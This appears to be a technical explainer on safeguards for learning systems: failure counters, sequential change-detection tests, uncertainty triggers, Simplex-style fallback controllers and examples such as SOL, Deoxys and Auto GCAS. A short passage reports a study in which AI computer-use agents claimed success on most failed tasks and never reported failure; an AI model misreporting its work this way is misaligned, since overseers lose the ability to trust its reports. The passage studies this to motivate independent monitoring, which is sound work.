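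A learner's normal failure rate is also hard to set, because it should fall as the learner improves. The wrapper could keep updating its estimate of the normal rate, but it might then count repeated failures as normal. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this with a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail at a task and keeps adjusting its alarm threshold. When the monitor adjusted the threshold only after successful tasks, it flagged 94.1% of failing tasks and gave false alarms on 8.2% of successful ones. Adjusting after every task reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor then flagged only 29.4% of failing tasks.

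### Tests that stay valid however long one watches

All four rules in the comparison will trip on a healthy system if they run long enough. A stricter standard limits the chance that a monitor *ever* gives a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor α-valid if this chance is at most α, no matter how long it runs.

Such tests work like a bet against the claim that the system is healthy. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which is multiplied by 5 after each failure and by 5/9 after each success. If the failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. A wrapper that trips at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever tripping falsely.

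CUSUM uses the same bet, since its weights are the logarithms of 5 and 5/9, but it tops the money up to 1 unit whenever the money falls below that. Without the top-up, the gambler loses almost all the money during a long healthy period. After 100 attempts with 10 failures, about 10⁻¹⁶ units are left. If the failure rate then rises to 50%, it takes nearly 80 more attempts to reach 20 units.

A better version splits the original unit into many small stakes and starts a new bet with one of them at every attempt. If the stakes are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, the stake for attempt 1,000 is about a millionth of a unit and has to grow 20-million-fold to trip the wrapper. At a 50% failure rate, this takes roughly 33 attempts. It takes roughly 60 for a fault that starts at attempt 1,000,000, while the CUSUM above takes 8.6 whenever the fault starts. The stricter guarantee generally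 leads to longer delays like these. Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no upper limit.

The alternative is to guarantee only a minimum average time between false alarms, known as the average run length. This keeps the delay from growing, but *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that it constrains only the mean. A rule could meet it with many early false alarms and a few very long quiet periods. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a test with a stronger guarantee. With a threshold of *A*, the average run length is at least *A* steps, and the chance of a false alarm in the first *m* steps is at most *m*/*A*. If *A* = 1,000, the chance in the first 100 steps is at most 10%.

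For most wrappers, a limit on the average seems the better choice. An occasional false trip does limited harm because it ends with the cooldown. Under the stricter guarantee, the delay grows with the age of the system, so the oldest deployments get the slowest protection. That guarantee makes more sense where a person has to investigate every trip.

### Failures that come in bursts

The run-length formula assumes that failures are independent, but in live systems they often aren't. A full queue or a slow network affects many attempts in a row. If a system still fails 10% of the time overall, but the chance of failure right after another failure is 50%, three failures in a row occur about every 78 attempts instead of every 1,110.

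Some of these bursts are real problems, and a trip may help. Others end before the fallback arm can do any good. Either way, an operator who set *F* using the formula would get about 14 times as many trips as expected.

More sophisticated tests have the same problem. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a betting-type monitor to learners that correct forecasts of weather, traffic, electricity use and similar data. They set the limit on false alarms at 5%. If the monitor's assumptions had held, at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have given an alarm, but all 135 did. Two other monitors used in its place, including a CUSUM type, also gave alarms in every run.

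Some of these alarms may have been correct, since real data can change, so Han and Qu ran two controls. When they fed the monitor independent random scores, it gave an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. When they ran the whole system on artificial data with no change in it, the monitor gave an alarm in all 60 runs. The system's scores therefore broke the monitor's assumptions even when the data hadn't changed, although this control doesn't show which part of the system was responsible.

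The response to the alarms, which reset part of the learner's memory and made it adapt faster, then did damage. On the weather data, it made one burst of error 12 times as large with one forecasting model. With the other two models, the learner went out of control in all six runs. The study covers a single design, and its response adjusted the learner rather than replacing its action. But it shows that an operator should count how often the breaker trips on normal data before relying on a theoretical false-alarm rate.

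An operator with a long record of normal operation can set the threshold without assuming that failures are independent. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses the block bootstrap, which draws whole stretches of past data at random, so that short bursts are preserved, and joins them into artificial histories. The method then adjusts the threshold until false alarms are as rare as the operator wants.

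This works only if future conditions resemble those on record. Hamadanian and colleagues found that general-purpose methods for detecting changes in conditions did poorly on computer workloads, which can shift smoothly, abruptly or with no clear pattern. Detectors built on features that engineers knew to be important, such as the rate of incoming requests, did better.

### Failures that no arm could avoid

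A run of failures can be good evidence of a problem without being evidence that the learner is at fault. If a network cable is cut, every arm fails, including the fallback, so forcing the fallback doesn't help. The BALLAST elections that failed because of lost messages are an example.

The simplest remedy is to leave such failures out of the count. Resilience4j counts every error as a failure by default, but engineers can list types of error that count as neither failures nor successes. This works when the cause produces a recognisable error message, but it can't separate an overloaded server from a badly chosen timeout when both appear as a late answer.

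Gomon and colleagues describe a more flexible method from hospital monitoring, a CUSUM that first estimates each patient's risk from features such as age, so that the death of a very sick patient counts for less. A wrapper could do the same with the features that a contextual learner already sees, though it could correct only for conditions that the system measures. Suppose half of all requests fail at peak load whichever arm the learner plays. If the test is designed to detect the same ninefold increase in the odds of failure as before, a failure at peak load adds only 0.59 and a success subtracts 1.61, whereas at normal load a failure adds 1.61 and a success subtracts 0.59.

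Comparing a server with others can reveal a common cause of failure. Envoy, a program that routes traffic between services, stops sending requests to a server after five consecutive errors by default, according to Envoy's *Outlier detection*. Envoy can also compare a server's success rate with the rest of the group's, but this doesn't single out any server if all of them get worse together.

### Late and missing outcomes

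The formula assumes each result arrives before the next attempt begins. If a learner makes 100 choices a second and a failure takes two seconds to show, the learner makes 200 more choices before the wrapper can count the first failure. Lowering *F* can't remove this delay.

Late results can also hide a run of failures. A successful request might return in 50 milliseconds, while a failed one is recorded only when it times out after a second. If the wrapper counts results as they arrive, successes from newer requests arrive between the older failures and keep resetting the count. Sorting results by when their requests started fixes the order, but the wrapper then has to wait for the slowest request.

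Hospitals have the same difficulty over longer periods. A chart that records whether each patient survives 30 days can't use the full result of an operation until a month later. Gomon and colleagues therefore favour charts that update continuously with how long each patient has survived so far. A wrapper could likewise treat a request that has already waited 900 milliseconds as partial evidence of failure. The wrapper could also act on the learner's uncertainty before any result comes in.

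Some failures are never counted because the agent doesn't report them. *CURA* (2026) studied AI agents that operate a computer on 361 test tasks. The agents claimed success in 64 of the 71 failures and reported failure in none, so a wrapper that relied on their reports would have counted zero failures. CURA's monitor instead uses signs such as effort and changes on the screen. With its false-alarm limit set at 10%, it caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the task, and gave false alarms on 6.6% of successful tasks.

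### Many learners at once

A false-trip rate that is acceptable for one learner may be far too high for a large group. Suppose 100 learners each make one attempt a minute and fail 10% of the time. With *F* = 3, each learner trips falsely about every 18 hours, but the group has a false trip about every 11 minutes. Reducing the group's rate to one every 18 hours requires raising *F* to 5. Each learner's breaker then takes an average of 62 attempts to detect a 50% failure rate, up from 14.

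A less demanding goal is to limit the share of alarms that are false. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) applies this approach to many charts at once. This goal suits operators who can tolerate some false trips as long as most trips are real.

Shared causes make the group harder to protect, because one network fault can trip all 100 wrappers together. Envoy, which faces a similar problem with servers, limits how many it removes at once. It always removes the first failing server, but removes others only while the number already out is below a set share of the group. A similar limit on wrappers would stop one fault from moving every learner to the fallback arm at once, but it would also leave some learners in control during a real emergency.

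## Switching on doubt instead of on failure

A failure counter can't trigger the fallback until something has failed. Some wrappers therefore check for signs that the learner's next choice is unreliable, and switch to the fallback even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Three signs of doubt

One sign is an unfamiliar input. The wrapper compares the current situation with those in the learner's past data and switches to the fallback if they differ too much. This technique, novelty detection, needs nothing from the learner and can act before the learner chooses an arm.

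Another sign of doubt is disagreement among models. Engineers train several copies of a model, together called an ensemble, on the same data but from different random starting points. The copies tend to disagree more where the data were sparse, so the spread of their answers measures uncertainty.

The wrapper can also measure how accurate the learner's predictions are. Suppose the learner that sends duplicate requests predicts an answer in 40 ms, the answer takes 90 ms, and the target is 100 ms. A failure counter records a success, although the answer took more than twice as long as predicted. If this keeps happening, the learner's estimates are out of date and its choices may soon be bad. Unlike the other two signs, this one requires results, but it can still appear before the first failure.

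A system can use all three. *AI-Driven, Timing-Aware Power Optimization* (2026) uses a trained model to help reduce the power use of chip designs. A fixed ranking rule takes over if the predictions in an ensemble disagree strongly, if an input lies outside the calibrated range, or if the model fails a calibration check.

### An early test on video streaming

In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) compared novelty detection with two kinds of disagreement as triggers for the fallback. They tested the triggers on Pensieve, a neural network that picks the resolution for each four-second piece of an online video. A higher resolution looks better, but the video stalls if the connection can't keep up. The fallback was a simple rule based on how much video the player had already downloaded. Pensieve did all its learning beforehand, so the experiment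 doesn't show how these triggers would affect a system that keeps learning.

The three triggers work as follows:

- Novelty detection looks at the connection speed. At each step it takes the mean and standard deviation of the ten latest measurements. A classifier that has learned a boundary around the training data then judges whether the last five such pairs (30 for artificial data) lie inside it. After three unfamiliar results in a row, the buffer rule takes over.
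- Action disagreement uses five copies of Pensieve, each of which assigns a probability to every resolution. The trigger drops the two copies furthest from the average and adds up how far the other three differ from it.
- Value disagreement uses five networks that estimate the future reward of one and the same Pensieve policy. It also drops the two most extreme and adds up the remaining differences.

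The two ensemble triggers act when the variance of the disagreement score over the last five steps exceeds a threshold several times in a row. Taken literally, large but steady disagreement would never trip them.

A very sensitive trigger looks safe in any test because it falls back often. To make the comparison fair, Rotman and colleagues adjusted the ensemble triggers until all three gave the same video quality on connections like those in the training data. Any difference on other connections then comes from the signals themselves.

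The experiments used six sets of connection speeds. Two were recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four were artificial. When the training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve without protection did best, followed by the protected versions and then the buffer rule. In the 30 combinations where the sets differed, unprotected Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule, and sometimes worse than choosing resolutions at random.

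All three triggers improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results in those 30 combinations. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, while value disagreement had the highest single result. Action disagreement had a slightly better median than the other two, but its worst results were so bad that its average fell below that of random choice.

Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies of Pensieve had learned different but equally good policies. Suppose the medium and long waits in the server example are almost equally good. One copy gives the medium wait a probability of 90%, and another gives the long wait 90%. By the measure used in the experiment, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each copy is 0.37 from their average, for a total of 0.74, although either choice would be fine. Two estimates of the success rate, say 0.80 and 0.79, would hardly differ. Because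 the copies often disagree about actions even in normal conditions, the threshold had to be high after calibration, and it missed real trouble.

The novelty detector also trained fastest, in less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for a value network and eight hours for a copy of Pensieve.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

Novelty detection reacts to any unusual situation, including an unusually fast connection. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) criticises it for assuming that unfamiliar inputs always do harm. The paper's system instead predicts where the machine is heading and calculates how much safety margin will remain.

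*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tested switching on doubt in a simulated local electricity grid. A neural network controls generators, batteries and transformers. If the members of an ensemble disagree too much about the value of the network's action, a conventional optimisation program chooses the action instead. The ensemble and four standard novelty detectors were about equally good at recognising unfamiliar conditions.

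The ensemble ranked those conditions by harm much better than the novelty detectors did. Its score had a correlation of 0.61 with the reward lost, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. The detectors' correlations were between −0.16 and −0.22, so if anything they gave higher scores to the less harmful cases. For violations of the grid's limits, the correlations were 0.46 for the ensemble and 0.04 to 0.11 for the detectors. Novelty detection was competitive in video streaming, so the better signal seems to depend on the system.

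*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) supports that with a broader comparison of 23 methods on 19 tasks in mazes, video games and simulated robotics. At each step, a trained "novice" could act or take a penalty to hand control to an expert. Scores based on the novice's own action probabilities clearly beat a novelty detector in 10 of the 19 tasks. No method came first in more than three tasks.

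Random handover, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more elaborate methods in several tasks. The score in this test is the average reward minus a penalty for help, so a method can do well without catching rare disasters. Random handover is still a useful baseline, because a doubt trigger is worth its complexity only if it does better than falling back at random equally often.

Zhang's trigger passes this test, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest. At one setting, the fallback ran in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from violated limits. Choosing the same share of episodes at random would have removed about 76% on average, so the trigger contributed about 18 percentage points. A less sensitive setting used the fallback in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess, about 26 points more than chance. At both settings, the fallback replaced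 the learned controller in most episodes.

In the extreme case, the learner makes no decisions. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a controller that acts on rules extracted from a trained system and uses a fallback where no rule applies. When the designers accepted only rules with a confidence of at least 90%, so few qualified that the fallback made every decision in the test. They lowered the threshold to 70%. A good safety record in that test would have been no evidence about the learner, which is one reason why the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) recommends reporting performance together with how often the fallback runs.

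### Deoxys: doubt that affects the decision

Microsoft's Deoxys falls back much less often because uncertainty alone does not trigger its fallback. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system handles cloud servers that stop responding. It can reboot the server or move the customers' virtual machines to another one. A model retrained weekly on past incidents estimates the difference in downtime between the two actions, with a confidence interval.

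Deoxys returns to the older, handwritten policy only if the interval is more than 15 units wide and the estimated difference is less than 1 unit in either direction. (Microsoft keeps the length of a unit secret.) Suppose the interval is 16 units wide and centered on the estimate. If moving the machines saves an estimated 20 units, the interval runs from 12 to 28, so moving them is better at every value in it. If the estimate is 0.5, the interval runs from −7.5 to 8.5, so either action could be better.

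The rule misses some cases where the model's estimate leaves it unclear which action is better. An estimate of 3 with an interval from −12 to 18 doesn't trigger the fallback, even though the sign is very uncertain. Testing whether the interval includes zero would catch this case, but would also trigger the fallback more often.

In production, about 2.3% of requests triggered the fallback. In an A/B test, virtual machines had 18.1% fewer interruptions with the fallback than without it, and similar downtime. Microsoft's better-known figure, a 53% reduction in average downtime, compares all of Deoxys with the old policy, so it doesn't measure the effect of the fallback alone.

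The 18.1% reduction is surprisingly large. If every request caused a similar number of interruptions, changing 2.3% of the decisions could reduce the total by at most 2.3%, and the real limit would be lower because the old policy would sometimes have made the same choice. The doubtful cases may each cause many interruptions, since a reboot that doesn't fix a broken machine can lead to another failure. Chance can't be ruled out either, because the paper gives neither a sample size nor a margin of error for this test.

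### SOL: checks in layers

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for small learning programs that run on individual cloud servers at Microsoft. Unlike Pensieve and Deoxys, these programs learn continuously on the live system. One raises processor speed when this would help a customer's software. Another lends out processor cores that it predicts will stay idle for the next 25 ms. A third, a bandit learner, sets how often the server checks which parts of memory are in use, so that rarely used data can be kept in slower, cheaper memory.

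SOL runs learning and acting as two separate loops, so that the second can still act safely when the first is stuck. It has five layers of protection, which work like this in the program that controls processor speed:

1. Data validation discards readings outside their possible range, such as a negative number of instructions per second.
2. Model assessment compares the reward received at higher speeds with the reward expected at normal speed. If the average difference over ten one-second rounds is too low, SOL blocks the model's choices.
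3. Default predictions replace the model's choices when SOL blocks them or when there is too little valid data. Here the default is normal speed.
4. Every prediction, including a default one, has an expiry time. If the acting loop has no fresh prediction after five seconds, it sets normal speed.
5. A final check looks only at outcomes. If the processor has done little useful work over the past 100 seconds, extra speed is a waste of power, so SOL restores normal speed whatever the model recommends.

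Operators can also stop a program at any time with a clean-up function that returns the server to its normal settings.

A model is hard to assess when the learner's own choices hide its mistakes. If the memory program rarely checks a busy region, it records little activity there and the region looks idle. SOL therefore checks a random 10% of regions at the highest rate. If the model's chosen rates would have missed more than 25% of the activity in those regions, SOL stops using the model's predictions.

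Wang, Berger and colleagues tested the layers on a single server by deliberately causing faults:

| Fault | Measure | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings invalid | Loss of performance | 17% | None |
| Model always picks the highest speed | Increase in power | 268% | 18% |
| Model delayed by 30 seconds | Increase in power | 36% | 3% |
| Memory use that is hard to predict | Time on target | 66% | 90% |

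The 268% figure comes from software that spent most of its time waiting for the disk, so extra processor speed was useless. The same broken model still gave good results on a database that benefited from extra speed. The delay began just as a batch of work ended, leaving the processor idle at high speed. Without the safeguard, the processor stayed at that speed for the full 30 seconds, whereas SOL waited only five.

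In the memory test, the target was to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from fast memory. The software alternated between 150 seconds of work and 80 seconds of sleep, a pattern chosen to be difficult. The 90% figure is with all safeguards on, and the 66% figure is with none.

The effects are large, but in each case the researchers chose a fault that the safeguard was designed to catch. The tests show that the layers work as intended, but they don't measure how often the layers would catch an unexpected fault in production.

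The memory test also shows why SOL doesn't rely only on its last layer, the outcome check. With that check alone, the server twice missed its target and recovered immediately. Later, the model stayed inaccurate for several rounds, and the server took minutes to get fully back on target. With model assessment also switched on, SOL rejected the bad predictions and avoided that failure.

Wang, Berger and colleagues call the outcome check a lagging indicator, meaning that it changes only after the harm has begun, while a leading indicator changes beforehand. In the program that lends out cores, the leading indicator is the model assessment, which measures how often the predictions leave a customer with no idle cores. That does no harm until the customer needs another core. The outcome check measures how long the customer's software has waited for a core. A failure counter like BALLAST's is also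 a lagging indicator.

The extra protection doesn't have to take much code. An earlier version of the core-lending program, without the full set of safeguards, had 1,900 lines, and the SOL version has 1,990.

### Doubt and exploration

Doubt triggers are harder to use with a learner that explores. In the earlier log of 100 requests, UCB chose the short wait because its success rate was the most uncertain. A doubt trigger based on the same uncertainty would force the fallback every time UCB tried the short wait, so the learner would never get the data that could reduce the uncertainty.

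Zhang avoids the conflict by separating the two uses in time. During training in simulation, the controller gets a bonus for actions on which the ensemble disagrees. In operation, the same disagreement triggers a switch to the optimisation program. A system that has to learn on live equipment can't separate the uses this way because it trains while it operates.

*SEVI* (2026) applies doubt triggers to robots that learn in the real world. It checks each action before the robot runs it, and substitutes one from a recovery policy if the predicted risk or the uncertainty is too high. The learner can still explore among actions for which the safety model has enough data. The recovery policy doesn't learn during operation, because it acts close to failure, where experiments could damage the robot. SOL's speed program takes more risk. It still tries random speeds in a tenth of its rounds, even while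 SOL is blocking its model.

Zhang had to calibrate the threshold separately for every trained ensemble because the ensembles' raw scores weren't comparable. For the same reason, a learner that updates while it runs would probably need its threshold recalibrated regularly.

### Confident and wrong

A doubt trigger does nothing when the learner is confident and wrong. In a plain bandit, the earlier arm with 4,000 successes in 5,000 trials has a UCB1 bonus of about 0.06. After 100 failures in a row, the bonus is still about 0.06, because it depends on the number of trials and not on their results. LinUCB's bonus doesn't depend on results either. If BALLAST used that bonus as a doubt trigger, repeated failures under the same network conditions would make a trip less likely, whereas its failure counter trips after three.

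An ensemble can have the same weakness, because its members learn from the same data. If a faulty clock recorded slow answers as fast ones, every member could give the same wrong waiting time. The members may also become too similar to disagree. Zhang's training method counters this similarity by rewarding them for giving different estimates, but it can't correct an error in the data.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) presents a filter that steers a machine away from situations in which its predictions are uncertain. According to the paper, the predictions can also be imprecise or biased in situations similar to the training data, where the filter is less likely to act.

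The learner may not contain the information that a good trigger needs. Danesh and colleagues trained handover policies directly on the test tasks, with access to the expert, to see what was achievable. In 15 of the 19 tasks, policies given the raw situation did better than those given only the learner's internal signals. They conclude that a learner trained only to do a task alone doesn't acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

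Outcome checks catch some of the errors that a doubt trigger misses. Deoxys uses both. If a server has failed more than ten times in ten days, Deoxys moves the virtual machines elsewhere, whatever the model recommends, and asks a person to investigate. About 8% of requests reached this limit, over three times as many as triggered the doubt rule. In 13% of those cases, or about 1% of all requests, the model had recommended rebooting the server. Zhang, Yao and colleagues later found that over 96% of those servers were prone to uncorrectable errors if rebooted.

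Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, search for actual mistakes instead of relying on doubt. Their system, REGUARD, looks for network conditions in which a trained controller does much worse than the best of several conventional methods. It excludes conditions in which every method does badly, so the failures it finds are avoidable. One of the controllers, Sage, adjusts how fast a computer sends data. On a fast link that occasionally lost data, Sage slowed down so much that it delivered 94% less data than a conventional method.

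REGUARD then compares the two step by step and turns the differences into rules about when the controller is too aggressive or too cautious. For example, a rule might apply when a video player has little video in reserve and downloads are slow. When a rule matches, REGUARD adjusts the controller's action by a limited amount instead of switching to a fallback, regardless of how confident the controller is.

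In tests on Pensieve, Sage and a program that distributes work among servers, the controllers lost 43–64% of achievable performance in the worst cases that REGUARD found. The first set of rules closed 79–85% of the gap without reducing performance in normal conditions. The rules also helped in difficult conditions found by other search methods. Hè and colleagues compared REGUARD with retraining the controllers, but not with novelty detection or ensembles, so it isn't clear which approach would catch more failures. None of the three controllers kept learning after training. If one did, its mistakes would change and REGUARD would have to search again.

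## What makes a fallback action safe

Tripping the breaker helps only if the fallback does better than the learner would have done. Neither a failure counter nor a doubt trigger checks this, so designers rely on having chosen a safe fallback, but "safe" has several meanings.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Engineers may call an action safe for any of these reasons:

- Its results vary little.
- They know its average result from a long record, and that average is good enough.
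- It never lets the system reach a forbidden state, such as a collision.

An action can have any one of these properties without the other two. A car parked on a railway crossing makes progress that never varies, but that progress is always zero, and a train may hit the car. In the server example, the medium wait has a known success rate of 80%, but individual requests succeed or fail unpredictably, and a burst of duplicates could still overload the servers. A slow delivery robot that stops whenever something is in its way may be certain never to drive into anything, but its delivery times may vary widely and be far too long on average.

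BALLAST's conservative timeout, which failed in every election of Wang's stress test, is at most safe in the second sense. A fallback for a learner that picks news stories probably needs only a known average, because no single choice can do lasting damage.

The third meaning depends on where the system is when the fallback starts. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that break no rule now from states in which the fallback can still prevent a violation. If *A* is the set of states that break no rule, the second set is

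$$S = \{x : \phi_b(t; x) \in A \ \text{for all } t \ge 0\} .$$

Here φ_b(*t*; *x*) is the state the system reaches if the fallback takes over in state *x* and runs for a time *t*. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) call a state admissible if it is in *A*, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe when it takes over in that state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because even with good brakes the car would need about 125 metres to stop.

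### Why a bandit hides the problem

A bandit problem assumes that actions don't change later situations. If the short wait fails three times in a row, the learner has lost three rewards, but the long wait is as good on the fourth request as it was on the first, so a fallback can never start too late. A contextual bandit has the same limitation. Its features may include speed and distance, but it ignores how the last action affected them.

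In a physical machine or a group of servers with queues, bad actions use up the margin that the fallback needs to work. The same fallback can be safe at one moment and useless a second later, so a designer can't establish its safety from average rewards.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers handle this with a design called the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on critical systems. It has three parts:

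- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. It corresponds to the learner.
- The baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system admissible from every state in a known recoverable set. It corresponds to the fallback arm.
- The decision module checks the current state, and often the proposed action too. It switches to the baseline controller before the system can leave the recoverable set, and returns control later.

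The decision module needs a margin because it checks the state only at intervals. A common method, according to Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one interval. The module switches to the fallback at the first check that finds the state outside the smaller set.

This trigger can fire before a failure occurs. It doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof when that controller changes, which suits a learner that updates all the time.

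Finding the recoverable set is the hard part. Engineers can derive a formula for it in advance, which makes the check fast. For complex systems, though, a formula may be impossible to find or may leave out many recoverable states. Engineers can instead simulate the fallback from the current state at every step. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is usually easier, but that predictions become less reliable further into the future.

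### A braking example

Suppose a learner drives a car straight towards a wall at a constant speed *v*. The fallback is full braking, which slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2 × 8), so a state is recoverable if the distance *d* to the wall satisfies

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{16} .$$

The car starts 90 metres from the wall, and the wrapper can intervene every half second. The wrapper counts a failure whenever a half-second step ends less than 50 metres from the wall, and it brakes after three failures in a row. If it counted only collisions as failures, it could never act in time.

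At 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres per step and needs 25 metres to stop. It records failures at 40, 30 and 20 metres from the wall. The wrapper trips at 20 metres, and the car hits the wall at 8.9 metres per second.

Under a state-based rule, the system checks before each step whether the car could still stop in time if it drove on for another half second. At 40 metres from the wall it could, because the next step ends at 30 metres and the car needs 25 to stop. At 30 metres it could not, so the car brakes immediately and stops 5 metres from the wall.

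| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Counter starts braking at | Result | State-based rule starts braking at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 35 m | Stops 28.75 m away | 10 m | Stops 3.75 m away |
| 20 | 25 | 20 m | Hits wall at 8.9 m/s | 30 m | Stops 5 m away |
| 30 | 56.25 | 15 m | Hits wall at 25.7 m/s | 60 m | Stops 3.75 m away |

Lowering the threshold to two failures would save the car at 20 metres per second but not at 30, where the first failure comes at 45 metres, already too late to stop. At 10 metres per second, the counter triggers braking much earlier than necessary. No fixed threshold suits all three speeds, because the failure count doesn't account for speed.

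Hamadanian and colleagues used a safeguard for their servers that switched off duplicates when a queue passed 50 requests. This is closer to the state-based rule, but it would be a full Simplex design only if they had also shown that switching off duplicates always clears a queue of that length.

### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

The US Air Force uses the same idea in fighter jets, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

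In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

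The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began this roll and pull now. It starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a buffer, touches the terrain on a digital map, and ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The F-16's system has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

Hobbs and colleagues rank preventing collisions third among the collision-avoidance system's design priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot in a study of the system said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an activation wouldn't count as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds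 before the last possible moment to pull up.

The evidence for this system is unusually good by the standards of automatic fallbacks. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate is below about 0.18% with 95% confidence, at least under test conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. There is no comparison group, but in a case like the one over Arizona, the aircraft would fairly clearly have crashed without the system.

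### Checking the backup plan at run time

Proving a baseline controller safe in advance is often too difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check during operation. At each step, their system does the following:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The baseline controller builds a complete plan that begins with this action and ends in a condition that is safe to continue forever, such as standing still.
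3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the system is uncertain, it calculates every state that the plan might lead to.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first action.
5. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next action of the last plan that passed.

In the braking example, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall. Driving on for one step and then braking takes 10 + 25 = 35 metres, so this plan passes. At 30 metres, the same plan still needs 35 metres, so it fails. The car then follows the stored plan, whose next action is to brake, and stops 5 metres from the wall. A bug in the baseline controller at that moment would not affect the stop, because the stored plan has already passed.

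The proof of safety is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. This proof would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem. If the advanced controller proposes only recoverable actions, and the other two parts never miss a safe plan, the advanced controller always stays in control.

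The design was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Adding the run-time check, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the closest distance was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with the check added, so the version with the check interfered less with the planned routes.

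The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system and a fast enough computer. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead for each.

### Learned controllers on real machines

A proof that a fallback is safe holds only under the proof's assumptions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that the switch to the fallback must happen before the advanced controller drives the system out of the region where those assumptions hold. The same group later measured how far a real robot's behavior departs from its model.

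Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path, and deliberately made its main controller steer wrongly. In a simulation based on the same equations as the proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs.

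The same rule let the real robot stray between 5 and 11 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking ten steps ahead kept the robot within the limit with either of two fallback controllers alone, but not when it could switch between them. Only a lookahead of 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within the limit in every configuration, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres.

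Jäger and colleagues found this margin by trial, so the proof doesn't cover it. The 15-step tests included 70 takeovers without a violation, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. In another test, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drove the robot three times with a 12-step lookahead. It needed about one takeover per run, each lasting about a second or less, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. The network wasn't learning during these runs.

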